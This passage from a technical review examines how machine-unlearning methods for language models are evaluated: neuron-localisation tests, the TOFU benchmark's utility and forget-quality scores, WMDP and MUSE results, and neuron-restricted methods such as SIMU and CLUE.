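None of these results show that a method has found the neurons where the model stores a text, because nobody knows which neurons those are. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by choosing which neurons would store the text. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They ran five localisation methods and checked how many of the altered neurons each one found.

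Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion test on passages the models had memorised during original training. For each passage, they switched off the top 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the lowest, then measured accuracy on that passage and all the other memorised passages. The table shows both tests for Pythia 6.9B. In the planting test, 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and each method selected 0.1%. The two accuracy columns are in percentage points.

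| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorised passages | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, values close to 0 or 1 | 46% | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Learned mask, any value | 49% | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 29% | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Largest activations | 34% | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

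All the methods did far better than chance, and learned masks did best. The gap was wider in GPT-2 XL, where the first kind of mask found 48% of the planted neurons and integrated gradients found 14%. Even so, more than half of the neurons the best method selected were not planted ones. In Pythia 6.9B, the first kind of mask found 82% of the planted neurons when it could select five times as many neurons, but most of those it selected were then necessarily wrong.

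These figures may understate the methods' accuracy, because some of the trained neurons may not have contributed to the memorised sentence. They also don't apply directly to NeuMuter. Chang and colleagues trained their masks to keep a passage memorised with as few neurons as possible, while NeuMuter is used to find neurons that make the model forget the passage when they are weakened. If several groups of neurons can each reproduce a passage, Chang and colleagues' masks could keep just one group, while NeuMuter would have to weaken them all.

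Integrated gradients did less damage to other passages in the deletion test, mainly because it erased less of the target. With 0.1% of neurons switched off, the first kind of mask lowered accuracy by 29 points on the target and 3.8 points on other memorised passages. Integrated gradients had about the same effect with five times as many neurons switched off. In the smaller Pythia 2.8B, however, integrated gradients did slightly less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

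The damage was greatest for related passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also made the model worse at reproducing other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible showed similar overlap. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method failed to find the neurons specific to each text or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the second explanation is right, no choice of neurons could remove one address without affecting others.

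Spreading the same number of deletions over many layers erased passages more effectively than concentrating them in one. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) similarly describes a memorised paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with the model's general language ability. It also cites evidence that attention contributes to memorisation, and a mask over feed-forward neurons can't remove that contribution.

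### Utility without a retain set

Unlearning methods normally train on a retain set to protect the model, then test on it to check whether the protection worked. NeuMuter instead trains on BERT's neighbours and tests with general benchmarks and perplexity, but neither substitute covers the passages that Chang and colleagues found to be most at risk. A neighbour of a postal address probably looks like an address without being a real one, so training on it can preserve the model's general handling of addresses without protecting any particular address. Perplexity isn't much help either, since in the deletion test it rose by only about half a point while accuracy on other memorised passages fell by 15.

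Whether that fall counts as damage depends on the passage. The texts Chang and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL include a widely used software licence, lists of US presidents and a journalist's email address. A programmer may want the licence word for word, while the journalist would presumably be glad if the model also forgot the address. A retain set would normally specify which passages to keep. Without one, the operator has to decide separately.

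Checking what a model still remembers of public texts doesn't require the original training data. Chang and colleagues found 105 passages memorised by GPT-2 XL without its training data, by looking for likely candidates. An operator could do the same with licences, poems and famous speeches, then check them after each removal. Private data is harder, because testing whether other people's phone numbers have become more exposed requires a list of those numbers. Wu and colleagues could count the 977 only because they still had all the Enron emails.

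## The TOFU benchmark and its model utility score

Without a retain set, an operator has to guess which passages an unlearned model should keep. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using invented data. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, makes it forget some of the authors, and tests it on the others. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the experimenter knows that the model learned about them from the fine-tuning data.

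TOFU also combines nine measurements into one score, called model utility. Many unlearning papers, including some on neuron-based methods such as SIMU, use it as their main evidence that the altered model still works.

### The authors and the reference model

GPT-4's trial set of 50 authors was too uniform. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model trained on similar text might predict such details even if the profiles were not in its training data. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

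The forget set contains 40, 200 or 400 questions, covering 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The retrained reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. A method may use computation only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out repeating the fine-tuning without the unwanted authors.

### Nine measurements

The utility score covers questions about the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Each set is further from the forgotten material than the one before. TOFU takes the same three measurements on each set, and each measurement ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

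Answer probability is how likely the model finds the correct answer. For a retained author it is

P(a | q)^(1/n),

where q is the question, a the answer and n the number of tokens in the answer. Taking the nth root stops long answers from scoring badly just for being long. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.35, but the measurement is 0.9. Questions about real authors and world facts come with several possible answers, and there the measurement is the correct answer's share of their total probability.

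ROUGE-L recall is the share of the words in the reference answer that also occur, in the same order, in the answer the model writes.

The truth ratio compares correct and wrong answers. Fine-tuning may have made the original wording of an answer unusually likely, so GPT-4 paraphrases it and also writes five wrong answers in a similar style. If the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might give the genre as romance. The ratio is

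R = (average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/n)) / P(paraphrase | q)^(1/n).

The utility score uses 1 − R, or zero if R is above 1. If the paraphrase gets 0.5 and the wrong answers average 0.2, R is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the utility score uses 0.6.

Maini and colleagues include all three metrics because each can change while another stays the same. A model may start to write bad answers while still giving the correct one a high probability, and only ROUGE-L would reveal this. It may also only appear to have forgotten a fact, writing a wrong answer while the correct one remains nearly as likely as before.

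Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine measurements:

Model utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉).

Suppose eight of the nine scores are 0.7 and the ninth, ROUGE-L on the retained authors, has dropped to 0.1. Utility is then 9 / (8/0.7 + 1/0.1), or 0.42, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.63. If the ninth score drops to 0.01, utility falls to 0.08, but the ordinary mean only falls to 0.62. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that high scores elsewhere can't offset a very low score in one area.

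This choice favors methods that improve the weakest measurement. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts utility from 0.42 to 0.55, while raising one of the others from 0.7 to 0.8 adds less than 0.004. A method could even lower three of the strong measurements to 0.6 while raising the weak one to 0.2, and utility would still rise above 0.5. The score also doesn't show which measurements are low. A model that gets a mediocre 0.42 on all nine has the same utility as the model in the example above, which has a single serious fault.

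### Forget quality

TOFU measures forgetting separately, by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Both models answer the questions in the forget set, which gives two lists of truth ratios. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each list at or below every possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means the test found no evidence of a difference between the models, while a value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence of one.

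A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. If the largest gap is 0.2, forget quality is about 0.4 with 40 questions but about 0.0000002 with 400. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), for example, a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model has a forget quality of about 10⁻³ on the 1% forget set before any unlearning, and about 10⁻²¹ on the 10% set. By the standard formula, these scores correspond to largest gaps of roughly 0.43 and 0.35. The model is slightly closer to the reference on the larger set, but its score there is about eighteen orders of magnitude lower.

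This complicates the common finding that methods which succeed on small forget sets fail on large ones. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested NPO, which trains a model to make the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. On Llama 3.1 8B, its forget quality was 0.81 for the 1% set, 0.24 for the 5% set and 0.00 for the 10% set. They suggest that methods of this kind disturb the later layers, which only turn an already formed answer into words. That may be right, but because the test becomes stricter as the set grows, some of the decline would have occurred even if NPO had worked equally well on all three sets. Reporting the gap itself would separate the two effects.

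Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested whether the underlying measurements detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, in varied formats such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They calculated how often each measurement gave a higher score to a model trained on the facts than to one that wasn't. The truth ratio did so 95% of the time, the best result among 12 measurements, compared with 82% for answer probability and 79% for ROUGE. This supports using the truth ratio to measure forget quality.

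The truth ratio did less well when Dorna and colleagues briefly retrained unlearned models on the forgotten material. It scored only 0.43 out of 1 for robustness because it rose faster in unlearned models than in the reference model, which suggests that some of the knowledge had remained. A model can therefore have high forget quality and still retain knowledge it was meant to forget. The most reliable measurement overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest.

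Dorna and colleagues didn't check the utility score in the same way. They used it to discard models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, reasoning that nobody would want to use such models. But six of the score's nine parts are probabilities and ROUGE scores, and there is no obvious reason these would detect retained knowledge better than forgotten knowledge.

### What the first tests found

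Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, and none worked well. The first was gradient ascent, and the second, gradient difference, combines it with training to keep predicting the retain set well. The third also uses gradient ascent but keeps the model close to its original predictions on the retain set, and the fourth trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. On the 1% forget set, Llama's utility looked stable, but forget quality never exceeded 0.01. On the larger sets, some versions of the models reached high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. For example, when asked about one author's plans, a model wrote that a successful series was "behind running running running".

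As expected, the damage mostly shrank with distance from the forgotten authors. When gradient difference removed 5% of the authors from Llama, ROUGE-L fell sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and almost not at all on world facts. A general-knowledge test alone would have missed nearly all the harm, which is a good reason to test at several distances.

### What a high score can hide

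All nine measurements use short factual questions, so they don't test whether the model can do arithmetic, write working code, follow detailed instructions or give a fluent answer several paragraphs long. *R-TOFU* (2025), a version of the benchmark for models that reason step by step before answering, also calculates utility from questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. It checks whether the reasoning reveals facts the model was meant to forget, but a model could become worse at mathematics without its utility score falling.

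Some of the measurements can also improve while the model gets worse. For example, suppose a question about a real author has four possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the other three 0.01 each. The correct answer's share of the total is 0.4. If unlearning lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.002 and the others to 0.0005 each, that share rises to 0.57, although the model is now ten times less likely to give the right answer. The truth ratio can improve in the same way, because it too depends only on the answers' relative probabilities.

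ROUGE-L recall does depend on what the model writes, and a collapse in it would sharply lower the harmonic mean. But recall only measures whether the words of the reference answer are present, so a model that gives the right answer and then repeats it for a page gets a full score. A low score is also hard to interpret. Llama 2 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.36 and 0.44 on TOFU's questions before fine-tuning, when they knew nothing about the invented authors. Much of each answer repeats words from the question, such as the author's name, so a model can lose a fact and still produce most of the expected words.

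The wording of the questions also affects the score. When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with paraphrased questions, model utility fell by 0.10 to 0.14 for all six unlearning methods. Part of the usual score may therefore reflect the model's memory of the exact wording it saw during fine-tuning.

One proposed fix, from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), adds a tenth measurement to the harmonic mean. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each of the model's answers about forgotten authors is not gibberish, and the measurement is the average of these estimates. If the usual nine measurements are all 0.7 and this one is 0.1, utility falls from 0.70 to 0.44. The new measurement would probably have detected some of the broken sentences that UUE produced about forgotten authors while its utility score stayed at 0.52, but it wouldn't detect a decline in long answers about anything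 else.

### Different scores under one name

Some papers calculate utility differently from TOFU. Kim and colleagues take an ordinary average of ROUGE-L recall over the retained and control questions. Dorna and colleagues combine TOFU's score with the fluency of answers to forgotten questions, scaled so that the model scores 1 before unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses "unlearning utility" for a score that balances forgetting against retained ability, so a model can raise its score just by forgetting more.

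The way model utility is defined can reverse the ranking of two methods. The table compares four methods on TOFU. The figures from Kim and colleagues are for the 10% forget set and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. SimNPO is a simpler form of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference, and RMU pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction when it processes material it is meant to forget.

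| Method | Utility in Kim and colleagues | Utility in Dorna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SimNPO | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.99 |

RMU ranks best of the four methods by one definition and worst by the other. Fluency is a likely reason. A random internal state tends to produce nonsense, and only Dorna and colleagues penalize nonsense about forgotten authors, though Kim and colleagues also saw some of RMU's answers degenerate. But fluency can't explain why NPO and SimNPO do so much better in one study than in the other, so the settings must matter too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that after NPO, models answered TOFU's forgotten questions with unrelated gibberish. This is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect score that includes fluency, unless the two studies applied NPO with very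 different strength.

The result also depends on when training stops. For two of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested, utility first dropped steeply while forget quality improved, then recovered as forget quality declined. Reporting the last checkpoint can therefore lead to a different conclusion than reporting the checkpoint with the highest forget quality.

Dorna and colleagues tried 27 settings for each method and still found that the way of choosing among them could change the ranking. They chose settings using only measurements of memorisation and utility, because an operator outside a benchmark has no retrained reference model to compare with. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* selects the version with the best combination of utility and forget quality, which is measured against that reference model. This is fair if every method is treated the same way, but it shows how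 well a method can do when the reference model is already available.

Model utility can also vary by chance between runs. When Kim and colleagues ran SimNPO three times on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with the 5% forget set, utility averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single run could have made the method look either quite good or very bad.

A model's utility score after one removal may not predict its score after several. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) gives a model a series of TOFU requests. Utility collapsed as the requests accumulated, both with gradient ascent and with training the model to say "I don't know". Restricting the updates with projections, much as AlphaEdit does for edits, slowed the decline for every method from the third request onwards. One rival method had the highest utility, but largely because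 it had forgotten little.

### MUSE, WMDP and broader tests

MUSE, another common benchmark, uses real news articles and copyrighted books. It tests whether a model can still reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. According to *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025), MUSE doesn't measure general ability, so the paper added MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After unlearning on MUSE, models scored 0% on MMLU with gradient ascent, 21% with gradient difference and 26% with the best version of the paper's own method. The 0% again suggests a broken model. The comparison covers only unlearned models, so it doesn't show how much ability each had lost.

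The task in WMDP is harder than the one in TOFU. The experimenter starts with an ordinary model and tries to remove hazardous knowledge of biology or hacking that it learned in its original training. There is no retrained model to compare against, and no list of everything the model should still know. Researchers usually add MMLU as a test of general knowledge, and sometimes MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations graded by a second model. The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B in tests by Kim and colleagues, who developed TULIP. LUNAR steers the model towards refusing.

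| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU afterwards | Hacking | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7% | 58.9% | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Gradient difference | 49.8% | 48.2% | 27.7% | 55.9% |
| NPO | 50.2% | 48.4% | 36.1% | 57.1% |
| SimNPO | 46.0% | 50.5% | 26.8% | 56.3% |
| RMU | 45.2% | 51.2% | 34.9% | 57.8% |
| LUNAR | 55.3% | 52.7% | 40.8% | 57.5% |
| TULIP | 37.0% | 52.8% | 26.7% | 58.5% |

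Every method lowered the MMLU score by at least six points when it removed biology. TULIP's utility on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.94, the same as the retrained reference, which suggested almost no side effects. But when TULIP was used to remove biology from Zephyr, the model lost about 18% of its above-guessing accuracy on MMLU. The models and tasks differ, so this result doesn't make the TOFU score wrong. But invented facts from a recent round of fine-tuning are probably much easier to separate from the rest of a model than biology is, so a good score for removing those facts is weak evidence that biology can be removed with little damage.

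The small losses after removing hacking knowledge may be misleading. MMLU has many questions about biology and medicine but few about computer security, so damage to legitimate security knowledge would barely lower the score. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* separately reports accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the removed material, which is a better check than the overall average.

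Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model still writes properly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP with Llama 3 8B, and added GSM8K and IFEval, a test of whether a model follows precise instructions. NPO preserved multiple-choice accuracy about as well as RMU and other methods that alter internal representations, but it did substantially worse when the model had to write its own answers. Critics of TOFU's score fear something similar, but this result concerns a different utility measure, and the same failure on TOFU might well have lowered ROUGE-L.

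Evidence from TOFU itself is more reassuring but limited. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested three-billion-parameter Llama models on knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following after unlearning. Adding the paper's technique to SimNPO changed none of the 13 scores by a statistically meaningful amount. The largest fall was in coding, from 45.1% to 41.5% on HumanEval, a difference of six problems. But both models had already undergone unlearning, so the comparison wouldn't show whether SimNPO itself had damaged the model's coding.

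Some general tests do find severe damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes 13 unlearned models as globally destructive, all of which lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the target. Eleven dropped to the level of guessing. The other two, Llama 3.2 3B models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, fell from 54.5% to about 40%. TOFU's score would probably have revealed the damage to the eleven, since a model reduced to guessing on MMLU is unlikely to do well on world facts. The two milder cases are more worrying, because a model that scores 40% on MMLU can still give a plausible answer to an easy question.

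None of these comparisons reports TOFU's score alongside reasoning or coding tests of the same model before and after unlearning, so none shows directly how much the score misses. The case against relying on the score therefore rests mainly on how it is built. That case is still strong, because the score can't reflect losses in abilities it doesn't test.

The extra tests can be simple. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tracks the unlearned model's MMLU score, how repetitive its text is, and how often a second model prefers its answers to the original model's. If the unlearned model wins far less than half of these comparisons, its answers have got worse overall. The survey *SoK* (2025) argues that developers should use the internal tests they already run before releasing a model, because unlearning benchmarks may not match what users expect. This is plainly right for a company that owns the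 model, but outsiders usually can't repeat such tests.

### The Model Utilization Index

Any set of tests leaves some abilities out. In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) suggest that examining a model's neurons might give some warning about untested abilities. Their Model Utilization Index is the share of a model's neurons that contribute strongly to its answers on a set of tasks.

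For each token of an answer, they score every neuron by its direct contribution to that token, much as FiNE does when it chooses neurons to edit. They keep the top 0.1% in each layer. They then count how many different neurons made the cut at least once across all the answers, and divide by the total:

Index = (distinct neurons in the top 0.1% for any token) / (all neurons).

Cao and colleagues interpret this as effort, and expect a more capable model to need less of it. They measured it on mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, mostly in models with seven to nine billion parameters, and fitted the curve

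Index = 26.049 − 3.534 × ln(performance),

with both quantities in per cent. A model that answers everything correctly would use about 9.8% of its neurons, one that gets half right 12.2%, and one that gets a quarter right 14.7%. Each halving of performance adds about 2.4 points.

Cao and colleagues' comparison of general and specialised models may be useful for unlearning. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with additional training on code. Its accuracy and index were both higher than Llama 2's on a coding test, but on GSM8K its index was higher and its accuracy was lower. The coding and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. They conclude that when the index rises on one test, the model may be losing abilities that the test doesn't cover.

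Their other results make such a rise hard to interpret. The index and accuracy rose together during most of OLMo-2-7B's original training, when the model was presumably gaining abilities overall. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found a similar early rise in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. When Cao and colleagues trained models on the answers to two mathematics tests, both accuracy and the index fell on unrelated tests. Damage can therefore raise or lower the index, depending on what caused the damage and which questions the experimenter uses.

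The evidence that the index reflects true ability is also rather circular. Cao and colleagues ranked nine models by combining the index with accuracy, then compared the result with a reference ranking. The average rank correlation was 89.4%, against 86.4% for accuracy alone. But they made the reference ranking by hand, guided by their own plot of the index against performance, so a small advantage for the index is unsurprising. The relationship between the index and performance mostly held with other ways of scoring neurons, but there were more outliers.

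Cao and colleagues tested ordinary trained and fine-tuned models, and Ying and colleagues tested public mixture-of-experts models and training checkpoints. Neither set includes edited or unlearned models, and the index's definition suggests it may not work well on them. The index always counts the top 0.1% of neurons in a layer, so if an experimenter switches one off, the next-ranked neuron takes its place and the total may hardly change. A broken model that repeats one word would keep using the same few neurons, and its low index would look like efficiency unless someone also checked its answers.

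The index might still be useful for deciding when to test further. If a model's accuracy on retained questions stayed the same after unlearning but its index rose, that would be a reason to look for losses elsewhere. To find out whether this warning is reliable, someone would have to calculate the index for many unlearned models on tests they still pass and check whether it predicts their losses on other tests.

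## Restricting unlearning updates to selected neurons

The masks used for private data can only weaken neurons or switch them off, while ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Several unlearning methods combine the two approaches by fine-tuning only the parts of the model that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge, in the hope of doing less damage elsewhere.

### Gradient difference

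Many of these methods start from gradient difference, which did badly in the first TOFU tests. It adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −(average loss on the forget set) + (average loss on the retain set),

where the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. Lowering L makes the forgotten answers less likely and the retained ones more likely.

Suppose each set holds one answer, and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the one to forget and 0.8 to the one to retain. L is −0.69 + 0.22 = −0.47. Training might lower the forgotten answer's probability to 0.001 and, as a side effect, halve the retained answer's to 0.4. L would then be −6.91 + 0.92 = −5.99, which counts as a large improvement. The forget term also has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

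The damage spreads because many facts depend on the same weights. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes for different facts in a small Llama model. By their measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, and "Salt contains sodium" about 10% as strongly. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by damaging what the model knows about capitals in general, and only the retain set discourages this.

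Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this explanation by training six small models on the same Wikipedia text. In each model, biology articles could update only one in 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, for a share of training that ranged from none to all of it. This separated biology from other topics in the models' representations to different degrees. They then removed biology from each model. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the least separated one, both with a weighted form of gradient difference and with RMU. With a third method, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. The training procedure may have changed the models in other ways, but the data and the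 unlearning methods were the same throughout.

### SIMU

Llama 2 was not trained to keep subjects separate, so an unlearning method has to find whatever separation exists. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) does this with the integrated-gradients search from DEPN. It splits each answer in the forget set into next-token predictions and scores each unit by its effect on the loss, using only three or five integration steps. A unit is "critical" if its total score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer, either 0.1 or 0.3 in the main experiments.

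The published formula seems to have the wrong sign. The loss falls as the answer becomes more likely, so a unit that supports the answer gets a negative score, and the threshold would exclude it. The code presumably reverses the sign or ignores it.

SIMU also seems to use "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean one number in a feed-forward layer's output together with the row of weights that produces it. Agarwal and colleagues count 4,096 neurons per layer in Llama 2 7B, which is the length of the running state, whereas each feed-forward layer has 11,008 hidden units. On TOFU, SIMU selected 722 of the model's 131,072 rows, each containing 11,008 weights.

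It then trains the selected rows and the attention layers with gradient difference and freezes everything else. The optimiser, Sophia, is second-order, meaning that it takes account of how quickly the slope of the loss changes. At each step, a weight moves by

η × clip(g / max(γh, ε), 1),

where η is the learning rate, g a running average of the gradient and h a running estimate of the curvature. The constant γ scales the curvature, ε prevents division by zero, and "clip" limits the size of the step. For the same gradient, a weight with ten times the curvature usually moves a tenth as far. SIMU applies its mask to g, to h and to the finished update, so the frozen rows keep exactly their old weights.

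The mask appears to cover less than 1% of the weights that SIMU trains. The 722 selected rows contain about 8 million weights, while the four attention matrices in each layer of Llama 2 contain about 2.1 billion in total across all layers. SIMU's description suggests that it trains all four.

Agarwal and colleagues compared SIMU with the same second-order method without the mask, using 400 of TOFU's questions as the forget set.

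| Model | Version | Exact match, forgotten | Exact match, retained | ROUGE-L, retained | Exact match, world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Before unlearning | 85.3% | 85.8% | 0.98 | 86.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Without mask | 10.3% | 72.3% | 0.60 | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | With mask | 20.0% | 78.0% | 0.67 | 82.9% |
| OLMo 1B | Before unlearning | 77.5% | 78.8% | 0.82 | 48.7% |
| OLMo 1B | Without mask | 22.8% | 78.0% | 0.76 | 38.5% |
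| OLMo 1B | With mask | 10.3% | 75.5% | 0.76 | 42.7% |

With the mask, Llama 2 retained more of the answers it was meant to keep, but also more of those it was meant to forget. Stopping the unmasked version earlier might have had a similar effect. The paper's overall score, which combines forgetting and retention, was 0.796 after rounding, both with and without the mask. In OLMo, the mask let training update 90% of the rows, so it hardly restricted training. The exact-match score on questions the model was meant to forget still fell by more than half, so differences of this size can't be evidence that the mask selected neurons precisely.

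The results on LUME, a benchmark of invented stories, fake personal details and real documents, are more convincing. Both versions removed nearly everything in the forget set from Llama 2, so they are easier to compare. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.77 to 0.62 without the mask, but only to 0.71 with it. However, when Agarwal and colleagues asked OLMo about forgotten material, both versions produced nonsense, "his his his" without the mask and "161616" with it.

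The SIMU experiments also varied the threshold for OLMo on LUME between 0.1 and 1. Selecting fewer rows mostly improved the scores on retained material. At a threshold of 1, the rule as written selects no rows, because no score can exceed the highest one. That would leave only the attention layers to train, which raises the question of how much of SIMU's forgetting depends on updating the selected rows.

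### CLUE

A single mask doesn't distinguish neurons that serve only the unwanted knowledge from those that also serve something useful. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate them by finding one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set. A circuit is a small part of the model's network of components that can nearly reproduce the model's output on some task. The paper calls the components in these circuits neurons, but it describes them as feed-forward layers and the query, key and value matrices of attention heads, which are much larger than single hidden units.

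CLUE also works out how the components depend on each other. In an AND connection, a component works only if all its inputs do, while in an OR connection, one working input is enough. To tell them apart, CLUE uses two tests. Corrupting a single input in a normal run stops an AND component from working, and restoring a single input in a corrupted run makes an OR component work again. Some components add up their inputs, so both tests affect them. CLUE treats these as OR in the forget circuit and AND in the retain circuit, so that it changes every input to the unwanted ability and keeps every input to the useful one.

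It then writes both circuits as one logical formula, in which 1 means "keep" and 0 means "change". The formula requires the forget circuit's output to be 0 and the retain circuit's output to be 1. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, assigns a value to each component.

Suppose a model can answer a hacking question in two ways. Component A can recall a known exploit and component B apply it to some code, or component C can work out an attack from how networks operate. Ordinary programming questions need both B and C. A fourth component, D, plays no part in either task. The two circuits are

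hacking = (A AND B) OR C

programming = B AND C.

For the model to keep its programming ability, B and C must both be 1. But setting C to 1 also makes the hacking output 1, so no value of C both keeps programming and removes hacking, which makes C a conflict neuron. The other route to hacking needs both A and B. Since B must stay at 1, A must be 0. This makes A a forget neuron and B a retain neuron, even though hacking uses both. CLUE does not change D.

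The solver's choice is sometimes arbitrary. If hacking required both components A and B, and programming required neither, changing either one would satisfy the formula. A component labeled a "forget neuron" therefore doesn't necessarily hold the unwanted knowledge, and may only be one of several places where a change would break the circuit.

CLUE trains the forget neurons for one epoch on only the forget set. It then trains the conflict neurons for five epochs on both the forget and retain sets, and freezes the rest of the model. Its standard forget loss trains the model to refuse and doesn't use gradient ascent. The next table shows the results of removing hacking knowledge from Zephyr-7B, with the film-review test SST-2 as the retain set. WAGLE is an earlier method that scores individual weights using gradients from both sets.

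| Method | Parameters changed | Hacking | SST-2 | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 55.5% | 72.7% | 62.4% |
| Refusal training, whole model | 100% | 32.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| DEPN | 79% | 29.8% | 73.1% | 37.9% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 38.4% |
| CLUE | 58% | 26.7% | 91.0% | 38.8% |

CLUE caused the most forgetting while changing the fewest parameters, though it still changed more than half of them. SST-2 accuracy rose well above its original level because CLUE trains on that task, so the rise doesn't show that the model kept its other abilities. Accuracy on the other tests fell from 62.4% to 38.8%. Guessing would score roughly a third, so the model had lost most of its general ability. CLUE's average on these tests never exceeded 50% across three forgetting tasks and four narrow retain sets.

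A narrow retain set is probably part of the reason. When Chen and colleagues used MMLU as the retain set instead, CLUE forgot more than WAGLE but had nearly the same utility. Components are also heavily shared. In the SST-2 experiment, 44% were conflict neurons and only 4% were forget neurons, so CLUE could change little without risk.

Restricting the second stage to the conflict neurons helped. When Chen and colleagues trained the whole model in that stage instead, SST-2 accuracy fell by 26 points and average accuracy on the other tests fell by 5. This supports training fewer components, but training the same number of randomly chosen neurons might have helped too.

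### Where the model looks up a fact

Breaking a circuit at any convenient point can stop a model from giving an answer while leaving the knowledge available by another route. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared places to intervene in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, using facts about which sport an athlete plays.

Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, select components with a large effect on the model's output. Guo and colleagues argue that these methods tend to find components that extract a fact and put it into words. They instead train only the feed-forward layers where the model looks the fact up. To find these layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose steeply between about layer 2 and layer 8,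 so Guo and colleagues chose the feed-forward layers in that range.

One test involved removing the sport of every basketball player from the model, then also asking about the players in a multiple-choice format. The fact-lookup, causal-tracing, attribution-patching and random selections had the same number of parameters.

| Components trained | Forgotten facts, original wording | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other sports facts | MMLU |
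|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0% | 11% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 28% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After training on the components chosen by attribution patching, the models never gave the right sport when asked in the original wording, but they still chose it 77% of the time in multiple choice. Training on the fact lookup components avoided this problem. Training the whole model came fairly close to the fact lookup result, though, so the advantage of fact lookup is partly due to how badly the tracing methods did. The randomly selected components were also trained with settings tuned for causal tracing, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

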